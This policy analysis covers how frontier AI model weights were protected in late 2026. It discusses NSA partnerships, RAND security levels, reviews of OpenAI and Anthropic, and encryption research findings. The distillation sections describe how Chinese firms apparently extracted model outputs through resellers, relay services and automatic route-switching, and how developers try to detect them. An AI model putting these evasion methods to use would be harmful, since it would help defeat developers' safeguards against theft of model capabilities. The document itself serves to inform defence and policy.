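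Together the six items cover much of what RAND thought companies couldn't do for themselves. But the memorandum provides no money for them and sets no security level for a partner to reach. Section 4(b) separately called for a plan within 90 days for AI computing facilities with "high security requirements". These facilities resemble the SL5 data centers Nevo proposed, but they are meant to give national security agencies more computing power, not to protect companies' models.

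Two months after the October deadline, there is no public sign that any frontier developer has agreed to partner with the center to protect its weights. Companies and spy agencies both have reasons to keep such an arrangement quiet, so this is only weak evidence that none exists.

### Testing a model is different from guarding it

Three days before the memorandum, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Like the memorandum, it gives the NSA work with frontier developers, so the two are easy to confuse. The order's statement of policy mentions protecting American intellectual property from theft, but the order does not direct any agency to help developers protect their model weights.

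Under section 3 of the order, the NSA and other agencies design classified tests of how good a model is at hacking. The NSA director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order says that nothing in the section authorizes mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

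A model could do extremely well on the NSA's tests while its weights sit on a badly protected server. The tests might show which models a foreign state has most reason to steal, as Lohn argued about Mythos, but the order does not require a developer to improve its security once the NSA has designated its model. Government access could add to the risk if an agency receives the weights instead of sending questions to the developer's servers, because there would be another copy to guard. The order does require appropriate protections against hackers and insiders when the government has access.

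The law firm Ropes & Gray thinks the program may prove less optional than the word "voluntary" suggests. Its *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points to the "significant institutional architecture" behind the program, including the NSA's classified tests and the review period before release. No comparable structure for protecting weights is publicly visible.

### Kosiba's remarks, the reorganization and the new name

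The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, gave the fullest public account of the agency's dealings with developers on 27 August 2026, at an intelligence conference in Bethesda, Maryland. He said "We want access to all the models" and described many conversations with industry, "especially the frontier model companies". Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* notes that he did not name the companies, say which models the NSA was using, or disclose whether any developer had let the agency try an unreleased model.

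Kosiba's reported remarks covered using and testing models but not guarding weights, although the deadline for the partnerships was less than six weeks away. Defense One points out that "access" could mean using a company's service, running a copy inside a government network, or receiving a model for security tests.

The NSA's interest as a customer could complicate its offer of protection. Defense One cites a New York Times report that the agency was experimenting with Anthropic's Mythos model to test American military networks and look for weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. Anthropic was meanwhile suing the Pentagon in a dispute over the company's limits on military use. Section 4(c) gives the defense secretary a role in the partnerships, so Anthropic might have to discuss its most sensitive defenses with the department it was suing. But an agency that relies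 on a model also has a strong interest in keeping it out of foreign hands.

In September the NSA began a broad reorganization. General Joshua Rudd, its director since March, told staff that five "mission centers" would replace the existing directorates, according to *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'* (Matishak, 2026). The centers cover China, cybersecurity, AI, combat support and global intelligence, and a former official said they should be fully working by January 2027. *Former NSA chief Nakasone says agency overhaul is ‘probably needed’* (Otto, 2026) reports that Nakasone supported the change but thought its success would depend on how the agency carried it out.

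The AI Security Center is separate from the new AI mission center. Section 6504 places it inside the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, whose future Matishak found to be unclear. The NSA might therefore need Congress to amend the law before it could break up the Collaboration Center and move the AI Security Center. The reorganization could help developers if it puts the agency's experts on China, AI and cybersecurity in closer contact. It could also delay the partnerships, because their October deadline fell during it.

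The AI Security Center became the Super Intelligence Security Center in October, after a government-wide switch from "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence", the president's preferred term (Terrill, 2026, *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*). The center's purpose did not change. As of late November, the web page for NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center* still placed it in the Collaboration Center and described its work as promoting secure AI in national security systems and the defense industrial base. The page invited industry to work with the center but did not mention the partnerships in NSPM-11 or the guidance against theft.

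### Voluntary help or binding standards

Mitch and colleagues studied seven American security regimes, in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals, health care and payment cards, and used them to design three regimes for AI. They added a fourth option, in which developers regulate themselves and the government helps those that want it. NSPM-11 is of this fourth type. The study's ratings are the researchers' own judgements.

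| Approach | Who takes part | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards enforced by the government | All developers of high-risk models | High | High | High |
| Authorization for federal use | Developers that sell to the government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry body | Developers that join | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
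| Self-regulation with government help | Developers that choose to cooperate | Low | Low | Low |

Under the enforced standards, the strictest rules would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Their developers would have to allow inspections, report serious breaches within 72 hours, and let government teams, perhaps from the NSA, test their defences. In Mitch and colleagues' example, fines for the worst failures start at $10 million, and a regulator could suspend training. The standards would target roughly RAND's SL3 and SL4, so even the toughest of the four approaches falls short of SL5.

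Authorization for federal use would be quicker to introduce, because the government could write it into its purchasing rules. Developers whose models handle top secret material would have to reach SL5, which RAND thought in 2024 might take about five years. A company that found the rules too demanding could stop selling to the government. The industry body would be weaker still. Mitch and colleagues found that enforcement by industry bodies in the electricity and payment card industries depended on powers authorized by government, which the AI industry lacks.

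The best argument for voluntary help is that nobody yet knows exactly what to require. Mitch and colleagues compared the 126 measures in SL2 to SL4 with existing technical standards and found no detailed standard for several important ones, including confidential computing. Rules written now might lock in the wrong methods, and companies might concentrate on passing inspections rather than stopping spies. Strict rules could also slow American developers but not Chinese ones. The NSA also needs companies to report attacks, and they may do so more readily if it can't punish them for what they reveal.

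Supporters of binding standards can reply that the companies that most need help may be the least willing to accept it, and that competition discourages spending on security, as Nevo argued. Mitch and colleagues also note that much of the harm from a stolen model would fall on the public. This applies especially to models kept for internal use, because the developer would still have its own copy and might lose no customers. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* considers the theft of such models the real danger to the country. Outsiders also cannot easily tell which companies have accepted help or whether it worked.

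The NSA has influence even without legal power. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, likened the agency's pressure on AI companies over encryption to "a secret regulatory regime". That dispute was not about model weights, but under this kind of informal pressure, companies can't be sure what the agency will ask for next, and outsiders can't judge whether its requests are reasonable.

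Voluntary help and binding rules suit different parts of the problem. The NSA's intelligence and testers might make a company good at recognizing a Chinese intelligence operation, which a law can't do. The argument that rules would be premature is weak for the basic measures in SL1 and SL2, which are well understood and which RAND's experts largely agreed on. It is much stronger for SL4, where some of the technology is unproven at the necessary scale. Congress could require the basic measures and prompt reporting of breaches now, and leave the harder measures to partnerships until the NSA and the developers have learned which ones work.

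## How well weights are protected in late 2026

A rival can take a frontier AI company's model weights, copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, or obtain the company's research findings. A defence against one of these may do little against the others.

| What happens | What the rival gains | What it still needs | Main defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | The whole model, including abilities the developer doesn't sell | Computing power to run it | Few copies and strict limits on outgoing data |
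| Distillation | Some of the model's abilities | Access to the original, a model of its own and computing power to train it | Spotting and blocking suspicious customers |
| Theft of research findings | Knowledge of a method or result | People and computing power to apply it | Limiting who knows |

### What outsiders have taken so far

Two of the breaches that worried lawmakers involved research. In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging system, exposing details of how the company designs its AI. In 2024 prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing AI trade secrets. The Cipher Brief cites both as signs of weak security at leading developers.

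In April 2026 Anthropic learned from an outside tip that contractors at companies that label data for it had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets software send requests to a model. The key gave them about two weeks' access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody took any weights, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

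No foreign state took a model's weights in any of these cases. That is only mildly reassuring, because a state that had stolen weights would try to hide it, and the developer might not notice.

According to DiMolfetta's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026), former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology. Their warning is good reason to think that foreign spies are trying to steal model weights, but a company can be a target for years without losing them.

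### The September 2026 advisory on distillation

The US government has made much more specific accusations about distillation. A September advisory from NSA, CISA and the FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns ...* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say these companies have extracted billions of tokens, in millions of exchanges, from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy and think the Chinese government probably knew about it, which is a weaker claim than saying the government ordered it.

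Generating ten billion tokens would cost about $50,000 at RAND's 2024 estimate of half a cent per thousand. Customers pay more than the running cost, but even many times that amount would be small compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

American developers restrict where people can use their models, so the Chinese companies disguise their requests. The agencies say these requests go through the developers' own interfaces, through cloud providers and through resellers that hide who the customer is. There is also a gray market in relay services known as "transfer stations". Teams of programmers share premium subscriptions to save money. When a developer blocks one route, software automatically switches to another.

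The agencies advise developers to do three things:

- Look for suspicious accounts, such as a new one that immediately uses its full allowance or a subscription with the traffic of a large business.
- Subtly change the answers they give to suspected distillers, to make the data less useful.
- Share what they find with other developers, cloud providers and resellers, because a campaign spread across many services may look harmless to each of them.

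Changing the answers is the riskiest of these measures. A developer that wrongly suspects an honest customer would give them worse answers without telling them. The changes may not fool a real distiller for long either, since the agencies say the Chinese companies already check the quality of answers for signs of such countermeasures.

Some details in the advisory are inconsistent. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but their list of sources includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after R1. The agencies may have combined campaigns for earlier and later versions of DeepSeek's models. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, a model whose weights OpenAI had published for anyone to use. The lists are therefore a poor guide to what went into any particular Chinese model,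 though these problems don't undermine the general accusation.

Anthropic made similar accusations early in the second week of September, in its report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The company named Moonshot and DeepSeek among the Chinese developers it accused of copying its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). Anthropic's report also says the company shared intelligence with the authorities where appropriate, so its account may be one of the agencies' sources and can't count as independent confirmation.

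### What distillation can copy

A distiller might send thousands of programming problems to the stronger model, throw out the bad answers and train its own model to produce answers like the rest. This works better when the answers include the reasoning behind them, because the weaker model can then learn the method as well as the result. The agencies list extracting such reasoning among the Chinese companies' more advanced tactics.

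The distiller gets no weights and has to supply a reasonably good model of its own. It doesn't learn how the developer trained the original, and it can't expect to copy abilities that its questions never drew out. Distillation does save it time and money. According to NSA, CISA and FBI, DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the data obtained by distillation.

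Anthropic has tried to measure how much its transcripts help a distiller, and it published the results in its August *Risk Report* (2026). A security blog summarized the report in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if the attacker collects at least roughly 10,000 transcripts and uses them to make a model clearly better at coding, hacking or biology tasks. To prevent this, it shows customers a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the reasoning itself. A smaller model also rewrites much of what the main model writes between the steps of a task.

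Anthropic tested these defences by training other models on transcripts from real use. The defences clearly reduced how much those models improved at coding and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed. Anthropic describes the defences as "not yet highly robust" against someone deliberately trying to get around them.

### Whether the weights still matter

If a Chinese company can copy much of a model's ability for the price of some subscriptions, it has little reason to break into a data center. It can also build on free open-weight models, the best of which are months behind the frontier. For a model already on sale, these alternatives are a strong argument against spending heavily on weight security. A thief would gain a short lead and a copy without safeguards, but would risk a serious diplomatic dispute.

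The objection is much weaker for models that a developer keeps to itself. Outsiders can't distill a model they can't query, and they can't download an open-weight equivalent until another developer has built one. Anthropic, for example, has an unreleased model it calls Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company uses it heavily for coding, agent work and generating data, has found a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks, and has no plans to release it. Anthropic told Axios that it trains many exploratory models it doesn't intend to release. Model 2's improvement was smaller than the one from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos, so stealing it might give a thief only a modest advantage over Anthropic's other models, but a later internal model could give a much larger one.

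Keeping a model off the market doesn't fully protect it from distillation. The contractors who gained access to Mythos Preview had it for about two weeks, and at about 700 exchanges a day they could have collected 10,000 transcripts. There is no sign that they tried, but a foreign state could use the same kind of access to distill a model it couldn't buy.

A thief can also combine theft with distillation. The Cipher Brief describes a "take and transfer" approach, in which a Chinese developer steals an internal model and then distills it into smaller ones that are cheaper to run. DeepSeek has already distilled its own R1 into smaller models. A thief who had the weights could ask the model unlimited questions and read all of its reasoning, and no developer could block the account. A state short of chips would then have less trouble using what it stole, though it would still need enough chips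 to run the large model while making the small ones.

Outsiders might never see the result of a theft. In its 2026 position on open-weight models, Anthropic argued that the most dangerous model may be one trained in secret and given only to China's military and its Ministry of State Security. A state could keep a stolen model secret in the same way, so the performance of published Chinese models is weak evidence of whether a theft has happened.

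*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says the company expects weight theft to become more attractive as it checks customers more strictly and makes distillation harder. Developers that follow the agencies' September advice therefore have more reason to improve the security of their weights at the same time.

### How reviewers rated OpenAI and Anthropic

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to Chinese and other state hackers. Two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below SL3, the RAND security level meant to stop criminal gangs and insiders (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Reuters could not verify the report.

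News reports differ slightly on the rating. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, puts both companies below SL3, while EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) gives the same rating as Faisal. The difference hardly matters for protection against a leading intelligence agency, because that requires at least SL4. But a company below SL3 may also be unable to stop a well-organized gang or a determined employee.

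Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, told the Financial Times that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". She said she and others had been warning about this for years. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser and senior NSA official, saw a mismatch between what the companies say about the dangers of AI and what they spend on cybersecurity. She thought they could do much more and that the government should require it.

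Anthropic disputed the way the newspaper described the assessments. It said RAND had carried them out without access to its internal systems.

### What Anthropic concedes

Anthropic's own August report supports much of the criticism. The company protects its most capable models under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard, which is separate from RAND's SL3. Anthropic designed ASL-3 to stop cybercriminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. It considers sophisticated insiders "out of scope", along with states that attack through chains of previously unknown software flaws. As Anthropic defined the standard in 2025, it does cover state hackers whose methods aren't aimed at a particular company.

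Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 standard in May 2025. The standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but the revised version excludes all sophisticated insiders, whether or not they work for a state (Anthropic, 2026). RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop an insider, so a company that did only what ASL-3 requires would fall short of SL3. Anthropic may do more than its standard requires, but this gap is consistent with a rating just below SL3.

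Anthropic describes more than 100 security controls, including a requirement that two people approve any access to the weights and a rule that computers run only approved software. It has also introduced preliminary limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, the measure that much of RAND's advice depends on. The August report lists ten controls, but Anthropic redacted its caveats about six of them from the public version, so readers can't tell which ones are weak.

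Anthropic expects protecting model weights to get harder. As it rents more computing power, it has to put its models with more providers, some with less mature security than others. It also thinks AI is improving attackers' abilities faster than companies can improve their defences. Anthropic recommends a more ambitious standard for the industry than it sets for itself. In its recommendations for all developers, it names RAND's SL4, as the blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

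In the August report, Anthropic also says that no frontier developer can currently stop the most sophisticated state attackers. Anthropic knows its own defenses but can't inspect its competitors' systems, so the case against OpenAI depends more on the reviews and on people such as Rosen.

### What a rating from outside can show

Reviewers without access to a company's systems can sometimes establish an upper limit on how well its weights are protected. If the company's published standard excludes state attackers, they can reasonably conclude that it hasn't reached SL4. They can also look for weak points outside the company's control. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a critique posted online, argues that a developer's weights are at most as safe as the cloud companies that store them. It interprets Anthropic's promise to withstand corporate spies as covering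 spies at those cloud companies, and argues that Anthropic probably couldn't stop them.

That argument is sound, but its conclusion depends on what a cloud company's staff can access. Encryption and protected chips might keep the weights from them, though outsiders can only estimate how well those protections work.

Outsiders can't see most of the details that separate one RAND level from the next, such as how many people can copy the weights, whether the limits on outgoing data apply to every copy, and how many layers of defence would hold if the others failed. An outside rating could therefore be too low for a company with good secret defences, or too high for one with a forgotten copy of its weights on an ordinary server. Confirming a rating would require inspecting the systems and then trying to break into them.

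Anthropic itself says it can't reliably stop a leading intelligence agency, which is strong evidence that it can't. It is much less certain whether either company is at SL3 or slightly below it.

### The encryption findings of December 2026

The government's latest worry concerns research findings, so good security for weights would not have removed it. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had privately told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that evaluates AI models, that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power, according to VandeHei.

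On 2 December the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) made the matter public. Their *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances* said the companies' discoveries affected some encryption now in use but posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to it.

Intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work and use it to make progress on breaking encryption, VandeHei reports. The companies say their discoveries don't affect the newer encryption standards designed to withstand quantum computers, so a stolen method would become less useful as organizations adopt them. But Faisal notes that the NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. Switching to new encryption after a theft would not protect messages a foreign state had already stored.

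A mathematical method, like the training methods in RAND's 2026 study, is small enough to send out within minutes, even under a strict limit on outgoing data. Guarding the weights still helps, because a thief with the model and enough computing power could try to rediscover the method. But guarding the weights doesn't protect a finding already in a researcher's notes.

The Trump administration asked the companies to pause this work, and VandeHei could not confirm whether all of them did. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to confine any further research to a small team coordinating with the agency. In a joint statement on 5 December, the two companies did not announce a pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

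Restricting access makes theft harder, and a pause would leave less to steal, but neither can stop someone else from making the same discovery. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic found their weaknesses independently, so a capable Chinese developer might eventually find them without stealing anything.
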